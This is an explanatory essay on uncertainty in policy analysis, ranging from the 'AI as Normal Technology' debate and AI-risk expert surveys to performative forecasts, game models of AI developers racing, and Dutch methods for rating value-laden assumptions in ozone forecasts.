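In an interview with the online magazine Persuasion, Narayanan traced some of the disagreement to claims that AI will transform the economy in only a year or two. Those claims are forecasts, so people can check them later, provided they agree on what counts as a transformation.

Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. An AI that raised more money for charity than human fundraisers might not refute the prediction about persuasion because, as they point out, people often give to charity voluntarily.

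The camps also disagree about the model, meaning how causes lead to outcomes, and their accounts could in principle be compared. Alexander regards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, as a crux of the dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor barely mentioned it in their essay. They replied that it would not lead to superintelligence, because the obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI lie mostly outside the technology. A self-improving drug-discovery program, for instance, would still have to wait for clinical trials. They do admit in a footnote that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement is achieved.

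Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI causes a disaster by acting against its developers' or users' intent, a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could help show whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the question. If misalignment is like the asteroid, research might settle much of the dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor can then still expect disagreement to continue only if the camps disagree about which research would count as evidence, or about something other than the size of the risk.

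#### The framing

One clear difference in framing is what to compare AI with. Alexander argued that humans evolved on the savannah under no pressure to get the best possible score in a forecasting contest, so there's no reason to think they have reached the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that human ability has always included more than biology, and they count tools, training and even AI as part of it.

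In a forecasting contest, whether AI has overtaken humans can depend on which humans it is compared with. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't). A 70% forecast for an event that then occurs scores (1 − 0.7)², or 0.09, and lower is better. Suppose an AI averages 0.15, individual experts average 0.20, and trained teams with simple software average 0.15. Someone who compares the AI with individuals can say that it has overtaken humans, while Narayanan and Kapoor can say that it hasn't, because teams with simple tools do just as well. Asking more questions would not settle the disagreement if the scores stayed the same. But if the AI averaged 0.08 and the teams stayed at 0.15, their prediction would have failed under either framing.

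The camps even disagree about how fast people are adopting AI now, and they could do so while accepting the same data. One survey found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but Narayanan and Kapoor stress that this came to only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Someone who counts users could call adoption fast, while someone who counts hours could call it slow. They could end that argument by saying which measure they mean, but they might still disagree about which one matters, since the number of users is a better guide to how many people AI can reach and hours are a better guide to how much it has changed their work.

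*AI is Not Normal Technology*, another reply, by oliviahelens, rejects the question itself. She grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. But she thinks the real question is whether AI might transform what it means to be human more than any earlier technology has, and slow growth in employment statistics would not answer that. She also objects to the step from "impacts arrive gradually" to "AI is normal technology", which is fair because a change can be gradual without resembling earlier ones.

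#### The word "normal"

Some of the argument over "AI as Normal Technology" is about the label. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks how "normal" could describe a future in which chief executives hand most of their big decisions to AI. A reviewer in Jotwell, an online legal scholarship journal, admires the phrase but predicts that it will lead to "constructive misinterpretation". Narayanan and Kapoor concede that "AI as Technology" might have been a better title in an ideal world, though they thought it would not have conveyed their opposition to treating AI as an exception. A reader may object to calling something as important as electricity "normal" without disagreeing with them about anything else.

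#### How tightly the bundle holds together

Narayanan and Kapoor warn that people who mix the two worldviews may end up with "an internally inconsistent hodgepodge". Yet in the same guide they say that their arguments about the economy and their arguments about safety hardly overlap, so a reader can coherently accept one and not the other. The second statement seems more accurate, because someone could believe both that hospitals and law firms will take decades to adopt AI and that a single laboratory might lose control of a dangerous system long before then.

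A worldview is easier to test when its claims can be judged separately. In 2021, Kokotajlo predicted what the world would look like in 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor call his predictions about the technology "eerily accurate", but say that his predictions about its social effects were mostly wrong in direction, which he conceded in a podcast. If they are right, his record supports parts of both worldviews, because it suggests that rapid technical progress was foreseeable but its social consequences were not.

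### Responses to ambiguity

Researchers and participants in such disputes have proposed several ways of dealing with rival frames. The evidence for these methods is mostly case studies and participants' impressions.

Dialogue aims to help people understand each other's frames and perhaps revise them. Narayanan and Kapoor took part in eight to ten moderated conversations over about a year. They say that people understand each other much more easily when they talk in real time, and that basic questions are easier to ask in private when people know the conversation will be edited before publication. The Antwerp workshop shows that people will spend time on framing if the agenda allows it. Neither case establishes that the participants' views moved closer together, and people who volunteer for a moderated conversation are probably easier to reconcile than those who don't.

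In negotiation, people look for actions they can all accept while keeping their own frames. Narayanan and Kapoor think that common ground on policy matters more than agreement in beliefs, and in 2025 they were preparing a joint statement with the *AI 2027* authors on where they agreed. But negotiation has limits here, because some policies that reduce one camp's risks would increase the other's. Narayanan and Kapoor's view of the main options comes to this:

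| Policy | If AI is normal technology | If uncontrollable superintelligence is possible |
|---|---|---|
| Requiring more transparency | Helps | Helps |
| Keeping powerful AI in few hands | Concentrates markets and power | May help to contain it |
| Making powerful AI widely available | Makes society more resilient | May release something nobody can control |

The camps could agree on transparency without resolving their other disagreements. A compromise on access might leave both camps alarmed, one because powerful AI would be too widespread and the other because it would be too concentrated.

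Working through the table row by row is a simple example of parallel framing, in which analysts examine each option under every serious frame without choosing between the frames. Quantitative storytelling is a more elaborate version. Its users check whether each competing story about an issue is physically feasible, compatible with existing institutions and acceptable to society. They have applied it to electricity in Germany and Spain, and to water and farming in the Canary Islands. The checks can eliminate a story that needs more water than an island has, which is another way for evidence to discredit a frame, but someone still has to choose if several stories pass.

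The remaining option is to impose one frame. This is quick, and sometimes a government has no alternative, since it can't both restrict a technology and leave it unrestricted. But officials may overlook information that only another frame would have led them to look for. The scientists in Cumbria wasted an experiment because they ignored the farmers' warning about fencing in hill sheep.

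## Uncertainty created by what actors choose to do

People who frame a problem the same way may still be unable to predict its outcome, because it depends on what somebody decides. In the invented lake, the council and the farmers may all agree that algae are the problem and that fertiliser feeds them. Each farmer may be willing to use less fertiliser, but only if the neighbours do too. The council can't learn whether the farmers will cut back by measuring the water.

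### Uncertainty about other people's moves

Strategic uncertainty is uncertainty about what other actors will choose, given what they expect of each other. The policy scholars Koppenjan and Klijn distinguished it in 2004 from substantive uncertainty, which concerns the problem itself, and from institutional uncertainty, which concerns the formal and informal rules for making decisions. Dewulf and Biesbroek, in *Nine lives of uncertainty in decision-making*, combined these three objects of uncertainty with the three natures in the revised Walker matrix. For the lake, their grid might look like this:

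| | Substantive | Strategic | Institutional |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lack of knowledge** | How much phosphorus the mud holds | What the farmers have privately agreed to do | Whether the council has the legal power to limit fertiliser |
| **Unpredictability** | How much rain will fall next summer | Whether an undecided farmer will keep to a deal | Whether a new government will change the law |
| **Ambiguity** | Whether the problem is algae or farm incomes | Whether a farmer who asks for more time is being careful or stalling | Whether a rule against "dumping" covers fertiliser that washes off a field |

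The grid is useful because the three strategic entries call for different responses. If the farmers have made a private agreement, the council can try to find out about it, or propose that everyone share their plans. If a farmer hasn't decided yet, there is nothing to find out, so the council can try to control the decision, negotiate a contract with penalties, or prepare a backup plan. If people disagree about what a request for more time means, they may need to talk about why they distrust each other. Dewulf and Biesbroek present such strategies as options to choose from and call for more research on how well they work.

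Strategic uncertainty can be hard to place in the grid because a farmer who has already decided may have good reason to seem undecided.

The 2003 Walker matrix lists human behaviour among the sources of variability. This classification works when the behaviour follows a stable pattern that doesn't depend on what the analyst does, as with the fire alarms in the Bronx. Strategic behaviour may not follow such a pattern. Suppose someone has played rock in half of 100 games of rock-paper-scissors. An opponent who studies the record will play paper more often. That gives the player a reason to stop playing rock, so an accurate record of past games becomes a poor guide to future ones.

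### Reactions to the forecast itself

Reflexive uncertainty arises because people react to a forecast or assessment. Dessai and Hulme (2004), in *Does climate adaptation policy need probabilities?*, defined reflexive behaviour as "actions explicitly influenced by information" and considered it largely intractable for prediction. For example, a weather forecast affects how many people go to the beach but not whether it rains.

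Reflexive and strategic uncertainty can occur separately. A farmer who reads a warning about algae and spreads less fertiliser, without considering what the neighbours will do, is reacting to a forecast but not playing a strategic game. Countries along the Nile can be unsure about each other's plans for major new infrastructure even if nobody has published a forecast. The two kinds occur together when a traffic service reports that a road is clear and a driver wonders how many others have read the same report.

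*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) goes too far in stating that every prediction about people affects its own outcome.

*The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) distinguishes private predictions, which have no effect on events because nobody reads them, from public predictions, which may affect events.

A public prediction can make the predicted event more or less likely. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives the example of a website that predicts a visitor will like a video and so displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. A report of light traffic can make itself wrong by attracting drivers to the road. These effects make it hard to judge forecasters by their results. If the council's analyst warns of toxic algae and the lake stays clear because the farmers cut back, they may conclude that the warning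 was wrong.

### The mathematics of a self-consistent forecast

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that reliable economic forecasting was impossible because any authoritative forecast would change the economy it described. In 1954 Grunberg and Modigliani, and Herbert Simon in work on election forecasts, replied by showing that a forecaster could in principle allow for people's reactions to a forecast and publish a figure that would still come true.

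Let p be the published probability of a toxic bloom, and R(p) the true probability once people have read the forecast. A self-consistent forecast is one for which R(p) = p. Suppose the risk is 60% if nobody takes precautions, and the farmers cut back in proportion to the published risk, so that R(p) = 0.6 − 0.5p. Then:

p = 0.6 − 0.5p

1.5p = 0.6

p = 0.4

If the analyst publishes 40%, the farmers cut back just enough to make the risk 40%. If the analyst publishes 60%, which was correct before anyone read it, the risk falls to 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%.

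A solution exists whenever R is continuous, meaning that it has no jumps. The gap R(p) − p can't be negative at p = 0, because no probability is below 0, and it can't be positive at p = 1, because no probability is above 1. Since the gap is also continuous, it must equal zero at some p. Simon made the same point with a drawing of a square, where any unbroken line that runs from the left side to the right side and stays inside the square must touch the diagonal. For forecasts of several quantities at once, the proof uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem.

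The proof shows that a self-consistent forecast exists, but not how to find it. One method is to publish a forecast and use the actual outcome as the next one. In the lake example, starting at 60% gives 30%, then 45%, then 37.5%, and each error is half the size of the one before. But if R(p) = 1 − p, the forecasts alternate between 60% and 40% and never reach the correct 50%. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a similar condition for machine-learning models, where repeated retraining settles if people's reactions are weak enough, given certain assumptions about how the model's errors are measured.

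A self-consistent forecast may also be undesirable. The council might prefer the analyst to publish 60%, because that would cut the risk to 30%. But the farmers would probably stop believing the analyst if they found out.

Even a forecaster who cares only about accuracy scores may have a reason to publish an inaccurate forecast. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) shows that scoring rules designed to reward honesty can fail when forecasts affect outcomes. With the Brier score, where lower is better, the analyst who publishes the accurate forecast of 40% for the lake expects a score of 0.24. Publishing 42.5% lowers the true risk to 38.75% and the expected score to about 0.239. This forecast is slightly wrong, but it makes the outcome easier to predict by moving the risk further from 50%.

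### Jumps and unknown reactions

Governments often act only when a published risk reaches a threshold, so the actual risk can jump at that point. Suppose a council bans fertiliser whenever the published risk of an algal bloom is 30% or more, and the actual risk is 10% with the ban and 50% without it. Publishing any figure of 30% or more makes the risk 10%, while publishing a lower figure makes it 50%, so no single published figure can be right.

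Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, avoids this problem by randomising the forecasts. For example, the analyst could toss a coin each summer and publish either 29.9% or 30.1%. Half the summers would have a ban, so the average risk would be 30%, as forecast. Perdomo proves that a forecaster can find forecasts that pass a chosen set of statistical tests even if R jumps and the forecaster doesn't know R beforehand.

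This is an advance on the 1954 result, but it helps little with a single decision. Anyone who knows the council's rule and reads "29.9%" can work out that the risk is 50%. The method also learns from repeated forecasts and outcomes. Its error shrinks roughly with the square root of their number, so cutting the error to a tenth takes about 100 times as many. Nobody could collect such a record for a catastrophe that might happen once. Perdomo also warns that forecasts can pass the tests and still explain none of the variation in outcomes.

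Even when R is continuous, the forecaster has to know it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, notes that this includes knowing how far people will believe the forecast. Suppose the analyst publishes 40%, but the farmers react only half as strongly as expected. The true risk is then 0.6 − 0.25 × 0.4, or 50%, and the self-consistent forecast would have been 48%.

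*Forecasting with Feedback* (2023) shows that even the best forecast may be biased if the forecaster is unsure how people will react to it. Suppose the farmers are equally likely to ignore the analyst, leaving the risk at 60%, or to react strongly, lowering it to 60% minus the published figure. Publishing 40% leads to a risk of either 60% or 20%, which averages 40%. Publishing 36% leads to 60% or 24%, and the average squared gap between the published and the true risk falls from 0.040 to 0.036. An analyst who wants the smallest average squared gap will therefore publish 36%, even though the average risk is then 42%. A reader could mistake this bias for carelessness or optimism.

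Real economies may be even harder to predict. Jordan's *On the predictability of economic events* (1980) found that even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

### Different risk figures from the same view of the technology

Estimates of AI risk also depend on how companies and governments react, because they can make AI safer or more dangerous. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 risks over the following five years. The experts judged the risks under two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments continue existing practices but add no new safeguards specific to AI. In the other, they adopt "pragmatic mitigations".

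Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. With mitigations, only five risks stayed above 10%, although all 24 stayed above 5%. Changing the assumption about how people would respond therefore moved 13 risks across the 10% line. That line is arbitrary, and Saeri and colleagues warn that small changes to the definitions of harm could also move a risk across it.

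One of the 13 was "competitive dynamics", the risk that companies or states racing each other will release unsafe systems. The experts gave it a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe under business as usual, and somewhere between 5% and 10% with mitigations. Take 8% for illustration, and suppose two experts accept both figures. One thinks there is a 20% chance that governments and companies will adopt the mitigations, and the other thinks there is an 80% chance. Their overall estimates are:

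0.2 × 8% + 0.8 × 16.6% ≈ 15%

0.8 × 8% + 0.2 × 16.6% ≈ 10%

The two experts agree on the danger in each case, yet one overall estimate is 50% higher than the other. More tests of AI systems might not bring their estimates closer, because they disagree about how institutions behave. Their Walker matrices could still look the same, because both experts might list "whether anyone adopts the mitigations" as scenario uncertainty.

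The difference is harder to spot when experts give a single figure without stating what response they assume. Even "business as usual" leaves some room for interpretation. If a company usually withdraws a system after an accident, one expert may count that as existing practice and another may not think of it. They would then give different figures for what looks like the same scenario.

Publishing the figures may also change the response. If the survey persuaded governments to adopt the mitigations, nobody could find out whether the business-as-usual estimates had been right, because an uneventful five years could mean either that the experts had exaggerated the danger or that their warning had worked.

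### Scenarios and policy-conditional forecasts

One remedy is to write a scenario for each possible response without saying how likely the response is. Dessai and Hulme saw considerable scope for combining scenarios with conditional probabilities. For the lake, an analyst could write one scenario in which the council limits fertiliser and another in which it doesn't, then give the probability of a bloom in each.

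Whether a pair of conditional figures is enough depends on the reader. The council doesn't need to know the odds that it will impose a limit, because that is its own decision, but a hotel owner deciding whether to take summer bookings does. Similarly, a government may be able to use the conditional figures alone for AI developers it regulates, but for developers in another country it also has to estimate how likely each response is.

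Policy-conditional forecasts, which give the probability of an outcome if someone adopts a particular policy, have a trap of their own. Suppose hot and cool summers are equally common, and the chance of a bloom is:

| | With a fertiliser limit | Without a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Hot summer | 60% | 80% |
| Cool summer | 10% | 20% |

The limit reduces the risk in both kinds of summer. But suppose the council imposes it in four out of five hot summers and one out of five cool ones. Among summers with a limit, the chance of a bloom is (4 × 60% + 1 × 10%) / 5, or 50%. Among summers without one, it is (1 × 80% + 4 × 20%) / 5, or 32%. A forecaster could correctly say that a bloom is more likely if the council imposes a limit, but a careless reader would conclude that the limit causes blooms.

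The same could happen with AI if governments impose strict controls mainly after frightening accidents. The person asking for the forecast can avoid this by specifying that the government adopts the policy regardless of how dangerous things look. That question is clearer, but its answer is hard to check because governments seldom choose policies that way. Governments also adopt only one of the possible policies, so the forecasts for the others go untested.

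### Game models

Game models try to explain the choices themselves. Suppose two AI developers each decide whether to slow down for safety or race ahead, and each values the results as follows:

| | The other slows down | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow down** | 4 | 1 |
| **Race** | 3 | 2 |

If a developer thinks the other developer will slow down with probability z, slowing down is worth 4z + (1 − z) on average, and racing is worth 3z + 2(1 − z). Slowing down is better when z is more than one half. There are therefore two stable outcomes, one where both developers slow down and one where both race.

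Palacio-Vera calls people "trackers" if they do what they expect others to do, as in a bank run, and "hermits" if they do the opposite, as when drivers avoid a road they expect to be busy. The two developers are trackers. If they both believe a forecast that the other will race, they will both race and the forecast will come true, and the same applies to a forecast that the other will slow down. Two experts could therefore agree on every number in the table and still make opposite, self-consistent predictions.

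The result also depends on payoffs that nobody can measure well. If racing while the other developer slows down is worth 5 instead of 3, racing is better whatever the other developer does. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, in which both race even though both would prefer that they both slow down.

Dewulf and Biesbroek cite evidence that in repeated games of this kind, a player acting alone does well to cooperate as long as the other side does. Two developers could follow this strategy only if each could see what the other had done, and it would help little if the first round of racing caused a catastrophe.

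## Finding and rating value-laden assumptions

An analyst who can't measure something, such as what two rivals would gain by racing each other, has to assume a value to continue the calculation. Kloprogge, van der Sluijs and Petersen (2005), in *A method for the analysis of assumptions in assessments*, note that two analysts working on the same issue will probably not make exactly the same assumptions. They call assumptions value-laden to some degree because each choice partly reflects the analyst who makes it. Their method, published by the Dutch environmental assessment agency, is for finding the assumptions that matter and rating how much room each one leaves for the analyst's leanings. They also presented it in a 2011 article, *A method for the analysis of assumptions in model-based environmental assessments*.

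"Value-laden" has a broad meaning here. An analyst may choose an assumption because of political preferences (socio-political value-ladenness), training in a particular discipline (disciplinary), a liking for a particular approach (epistemic), or a deadline that leaves no time for anything better (practical). Most people would call only political preferences a matter of values.

### Mapping the calculation chain

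Kloprogge and her colleagues tried the method on two forecasts from the fifth Dutch Environmental Outlook, published in 2000, which looked ahead to 2030. One estimated how many people in the Netherlands would die early or need emergency hospital treatment because of ground-level ozone. This ozone forms when sunlight acts on nitrogen oxides and volatile organic compounds, and it can harm people's breathing.

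They began by reconstructing the calculation chain, meaning every calculation that led to the final figure, from documents and interviews with the people who had done the work. The ozone chain had five links:

1. Scenarios gave the future population and economy.
2. Analysts estimated emissions in the Netherlands and abroad.
3. A computer model turned the emissions into ozone levels for squares 50 kilometres wide.
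4. Analysts combined the ozone levels with where people of each age would live.
5. They estimated deaths and hospital admissions using relative risks from two Dutch studies. (A relative risk is the rate of illness among exposed people divided by the rate among unexposed people.)

At each link, the researchers looked for choices and wrote down the assumption behind each one. Some were explicit, such as the assumption that emissions abroad would be the same in both economic scenarios. They had to deduce others, such as the assumption that ozone is spread evenly across each square. This gave them 18 assumptions. They then held a workshop with five participants, who added six more, making 24.

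The second step is to pick out the key assumptions. A sensitivity analysis would be the best way to do this, but it requires formulating and quantifying an alternative to each assumption, which sometimes means building a new model. The researchers therefore relied on the participants' estimates. Each participant was asked to choose seven assumptions and rank them, giving seven points to the most important and one to the least. Fourteen of the 24 assumptions received at least one point and counted as key.

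### The assumption matrix

The participants then scored each key assumption from 0 to 2, using a simpler relative of the 0 to 4 pedigree matrices in NUSAP. In substance, it looks like this:

| Criterion | Score 2 | Score 0 | What a low score may reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situational limitations | Limits on time, money or data hardly affected the choice | Without them, the analyst would have assumed something totally different | Practical pressure |
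| Plausibility | Plausible | Fictive or speculative | Room for the analyst's preferred approach |
| Choice space | Hardly any alternatives | Ample alternatives | Room for the analyst's preferred approach |
| Agreement among peers | Many would have assumed the same | Few would | The analyst's training or preferred approach |
| Agreement among stakeholders | Many would have assumed the same | Few would | A social or political outlook |
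| Sensitivity to the analyst's view and interests | Choice hardly sensitive | Choice sensitive | The analyst's own social or political outlook |
| Influence on results | Local influence only | Largely determines the final result | How much the assumption matters |

A moderator leads a short discussion of each criterion, and then each participant writes a score on a card. The participants therefore work from the same information without having to agree. The scores for the first six criteria are averaged, and the score for the seventh is kept separate.

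Kloprogge and colleagues used three scores because they couldn't think of useful descriptions for more. They later regretted this, because two people who would both have given 0.5 may write down 0 and 1 and appear to disagree. PBL now recommends five scores, though its version of the matrix still has descriptions for only three.

Only two of the six criteria, agreement among stakeholders and sensitivity to the analyst's view and interests, bear directly on values in the ordinary sense. Participants found the first hard to score. Sometimes they didn't know what stakeholders would assume, and sometimes the answer depended on which stakeholders they had in mind. Everyone at the workshop was an expert, so there were no stakeholders to ask, and some participants suggested inviting them next time. An earlier suggestion, from the Antwerp workshop on waste incinerators, was that stakeholders could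 choose an expert they trust to take part for them when the questions are technical.

### The weak links in the ozone forecast

A weak link is an assumption with a low average score and a strong influence on the result. The method uses a diagnostic diagram like NUSAP's to find weak links. Here are the average scores for four of the ozone assumptions, leaving out situational limitations. A low figure in the last column means a strong influence.

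| Assumption | Plausibility | Choice space | Peers | Stakeholders | Analyst's interests | Mean of all six | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the relative risk is uncertain in the last link | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Background ozone stays constant worldwide | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| A different mix of pollutants won't change the relative risk | 0.0 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.2 |
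| Harm rises in a straight line with ozone | 1.4 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.6 |

The first two were the weakest links. As an example of the problem with the first, suppose 10,000 people would die in a year without ozone, and the relative risk is 1.05, give or take 0.02. Ozone then causes 500 extra deaths, with a range of 300 to 700. That range covers only the uncertainty in the relative risk. It leaves out the chance that doctors find better treatments by 2030, or that people spend more time indoors. The second matters because some of the ozone over the Netherlands comes from elsewhere. If the worldwide level rises, Dutch deaths could rise even while Dutch emissions fall.

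The other two weak links were the assumption that today's worst weather for ozone will still be the worst in future, and the assumption that emissions per unit of activity and economic growth develop in step across Europe. The workshop participants supplied three of the four weak links, which were missing from the researchers' original list. This is a good reason to bring in outsiders, although people may also rate an assumption as more important when their own group has just come up with it.

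The average leaves out some of what the participants said. They unanimously called the assumption about the mix of pollutants speculative and thought it very strongly influenced the result. It still wasn't listed as a weak link, because it had hardly any alternatives and everyone thought most peers would have assumed the same. Those are good reasons not to blame the analyst, but they don't make the forecast more reliable.

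The ranking also depends on which criteria go into the average. If we average only the two that concern social and political values, the straight-line assumption scores (1.0 + 0.2) / 2, or 0.6, the lowest of all 14. The assumption about the relative risk, which is the weakest link overall, scores (1.2 + 1.4) / 2, or 1.3, which is among the highest. The published list of weak links is therefore closer to a list of the assumptions with the poorest support than to a list of the most political ones.

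None of these figures deserves much weight on its own. Three people cancelled before the ozone workshop, and the remaining five included a note taker and the facilitator, van der Sluijs, who had helped devise the method. His instructions also affected the ranking. He had told the group to choose assumptions for their influence, their policy relevance or both, and the assumption about emissions abroad came second even though the group later gave it only 1.1 for influence.

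A second group, of eight people, examined a forecast of how climate change would alter the length of the growing season. The average scores for the forecast's seven key assumptions all fell between 0.9 and 1.2, so the diagram barely separated them. Individual scores also varied more than in the ozone group. Members of the second group had scored the assumptions without discussing each criterion first, and the ozone group's scores also diverged more on the seven assumptions that its members scored alone afterwards. Kloprogge and colleagues think discussion may have given people useful information or nudged them towards agreement, and they want the moderator to stop a group from reaching a quick consensus.

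One of the weak links in the growing-season forecast was the assumption that the length of the growing season was worth reporting. This is a framing choice that no sensitivity analysis would have revealed. Participants in the Antwerp workshop spent most of their time on choices of this kind.

### Revising and reporting

Once the participants have found the weak links, they look at why each one scored badly. If the analyst was short of time or data, the agency may be able to provide more. If the assumption is speculative, the participants can look for a better one, if there are alternatives.

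The analysts can then replace an assumption, or at least test how much the result depends on it. When people have good reasons for different assumptions, the analysts can run the whole chain with each and report several results. Finally, they publish the key assumptions, the alternatives and how robust the result is. Kloprogge and her colleagues stress that the purpose is not to raise the scores or make everyone agree.

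They couldn't try these last steps on the ozone forecast because the Outlook was already in print, and they recommend using the method while an assessment is still under way. The workshop therefore showed that experts can find and score assumptions in an afternoon, but it didn't test whether doing so improves forecasts.

Others have since used it. Honingh applied it in 2004 to a model of ammonia emissions from Dutch farms, in a room with linked computers that processed the scores immediately, so the group could discuss the results in the same session. At the ozone workshop, the organisers had processed the scores after the participants had left.

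*Critical appraisal of assumptions in chains of model calculations* (van der Sluijs and Wardekker, 2015) examined a series of linked models that projected the local effects of climate change on water, farming and nature at Baakse Beek, in the Netherlands. Linked models need extra assumptions because, as PBL notes, the output of one often doesn't fit the input of the next. For example, if one model gives the groundwater level every day and a model of plant growth accepts only one figure a year, somebody has to decide whether to use the yearly average or the figure for the driest month. A marsh that dries out every August might look healthy if they use the average and doomed if they use the driest month. The choice may be missing from both models' documentation because it concerns how the models are linked.

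### When others would have assumed something else

Two of the criteria rest on the idea that if other people would have made a different assumption, the analyst's own leanings may be involved. The reasoning is roughly that if the evidence had settled the matter, everyone would have assumed the same thing. Since they wouldn't have, something besides the evidence, possibly a value, influenced the choice.

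An assumption that few other analysts would make isn't necessarily value-laden. The analyst may have had better or worse data than everyone else, or made a mistake. The choice may also have been arbitrary, which Kloprogge and colleagues acknowledge can happen when an analyst has no reason to prefer one assumption to another. For example, an analyst who simulates rainfall has to choose a number to start the computer's random sequence. Hardly anyone else would pick the same number from the millions available, but nobody's interests depend on it.

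The assumption about background ozone is a more serious case. The participants thought alternatives were plentiful and few peers would have made the same assumption, but also that the choice depended little on the analyst's interests. It may just have been the simplest thing to assume.

The inference also fails in the other direction, because a whole profession can share a value-laden assumption. Everyone at the workshop gave the straight-line assumption the top score for agreement among peers, yet nearly everyone thought it highly sensitive to the analyst's view and interests. As an invented example, suppose 10 million people breathe air with 60 micrograms of ozone per cubic metre, and every 10 micrograms causes one extra death a year per million people. If the line runs down to zero, ozone kills 10 × 6 = 60 people a year. If ozone is harmless below 50 micrograms, only the last 10 micrograms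 count, and it kills 10 people a year. A health campaigner and a car manufacturer would probably prefer different versions.

Some shared assumptions are purely value judgments. An analyst who reports a single total for deaths counts a child's death the same as the death of a dying man who lost a week of life. Many analysts would do this without questioning it, so the assumption would score well for agreement among peers, but no measurement could show that it is right.

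Kloprogge and her colleagues claim to rate only potential value-ladenness. They say nobody can assess actual value-ladenness, because that would require knowing exactly why the analyst made each choice, and analysts don't fully know that themselves. This largely deals with the first set of counterexamples, since an arbitrary choice leaves room for values even if none influenced it. It doesn't deal with the second set, where the peer score is high because the profession shares a value. A separate criterion in the matrix can catch such cases, but only if somebody in the room notices the value.

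PBL warns that peer agreement is also a poor guide to controversy. An assumption that a small minority of scientists fiercely disputes can still get the top score, because most peers accept it. An assumption can also get a 0 without any controversy, if the analyst chose differently from peers who all agree with each other.

A better test for values is to hold the evidence fixed and change the interests. Suppose a manufacturer's analyst reports 10 deaths and a campaigner's analyst reports 60. If each reruns the calculation with the other's assumption about low levels of ozone and the two figures swap, that assumption explains the difference. They can then ask each other what would change their minds. If both would accept a large study of people who breathe very little ozone, they have a model disagreement about how ozone harms people. But they may agree that the evidence is inconclusive, and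 one would rather risk too many regulations while the other would rather risk too many deaths. In that case they disagree about values, and their choice of assumption reflects that. They could have used the assumption matrix to find the assumption, but they would still have had to talk to learn why they disagreed about it. They also needed two calculations to compare, which people arguing about AI risk often don't have.

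### Sensitivity auditing

A result can hold steady in a sensitivity analysis and still answer the wrong question. Andrea Saltelli and several colleagues, including Funtowicz and van der Sluijs, proposed sensitivity auditing in 2013 to address this problem. It is a seven-point checklist for models that governments use to make decisions, and it covers the whole process of producing the result.

Some of the points are technical. The auditor checks whether the mathematics is more complicated than the problem needs, whether anyone has used the model for something it wasn't intended for, and whether the uncertainty and sensitivity analyses were thorough. Other points concern openness, such as whether outsiders can understand the model and whether the modellers searched for its faults before their critics did. The auditor also looks for hidden assumptions and considers whether the model addresses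 the right problem.

Finally, the auditor checks whether anyone has made the inputs look more certain than they are, or less certain to avoid regulation. Modellers have plenty of scope to do either. Hornberger and Spear argued in 1981 that simulation models are so flexible that modellers can make them produce "virtually any desired behaviour", often with a plausible structure and plausible numbers.

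An audit is broader than the assumption method but shallower. Kloprogge and her colleagues take one result, list every assumption they can find behind it and score the important ones. An auditor considers the model, its purpose and the people behind it, and doesn't have to score anything. For the ozone forecast, the workshop could identify the weakest of 14 assumptions. An auditor might have asked why the Outlook counted deaths from ozone at all, and who would gain from a high or a low figure.

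According to the European Commission's guidelines on impact assessment, auditing is more suitable than sensitivity analysis alone when stakeholders disagree seriously about the nature of the problem. That is sensible advice, but an auditor needs judgment to follow it. The stakeholders often disagree about whether the model addresses the right problem, so auditors hired by opposite sides could reach opposite verdicts using the same checklist.

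### Ammunition for interested parties

A list of a forecast's weakest assumptions is useful to anyone who wants to discredit the forecast. Five experts all gave the ozone forecast's top-ranked assumption 0 for plausibility. A company that wanted to delay limits on emissions could truthfully announce that experts had called a key part of the forecast speculative, without mentioning that the same is true of many forecasts nobody has examined.

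Kloprogge and colleagues' argument for openness partly answers this worry. They argue that hidden assumptions are dangerous too, because they can lead to scandal and loss of trust when somebody exposes them. In two earlier cases, critics found weaknesses without a list from the modellers. In 1984, Keepin and Wynne complained of "informal guesswork" in an international institute's energy scenarios. In 1999, Hans de Kwaadsteniet accused his employer, the Dutch public health institute, of deceiving the public with poorly tested computer models that relied on few measurements, and his accusation started a long public debate about the use of models in assessments.

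They also want analysts to review every assumption that affects the result, because people arguing in public tend to focus on the few that look political. A complete list makes selective quotation easier to spot, but probably doesn't make it less common. Publishing how much the result changes when the weak assumptions change is a stronger safeguard. If the forecast of deaths stays high under every reasonable alternative, an opponent gains little by pointing out that one assumption is speculative.

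That safeguard works only if the analysts run the alternatives, which takes the most work, and the workshop used estimates instead. Readers also can't tell from the scores alone which way an error would go. If background ozone is rising, for example, the forecast is too low and the case for regulation is stronger than it looked, yet an opponent of regulation may present the low score for background ozone as a reason to relax.

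## How the Dutch environmental assessment agency used the guidance

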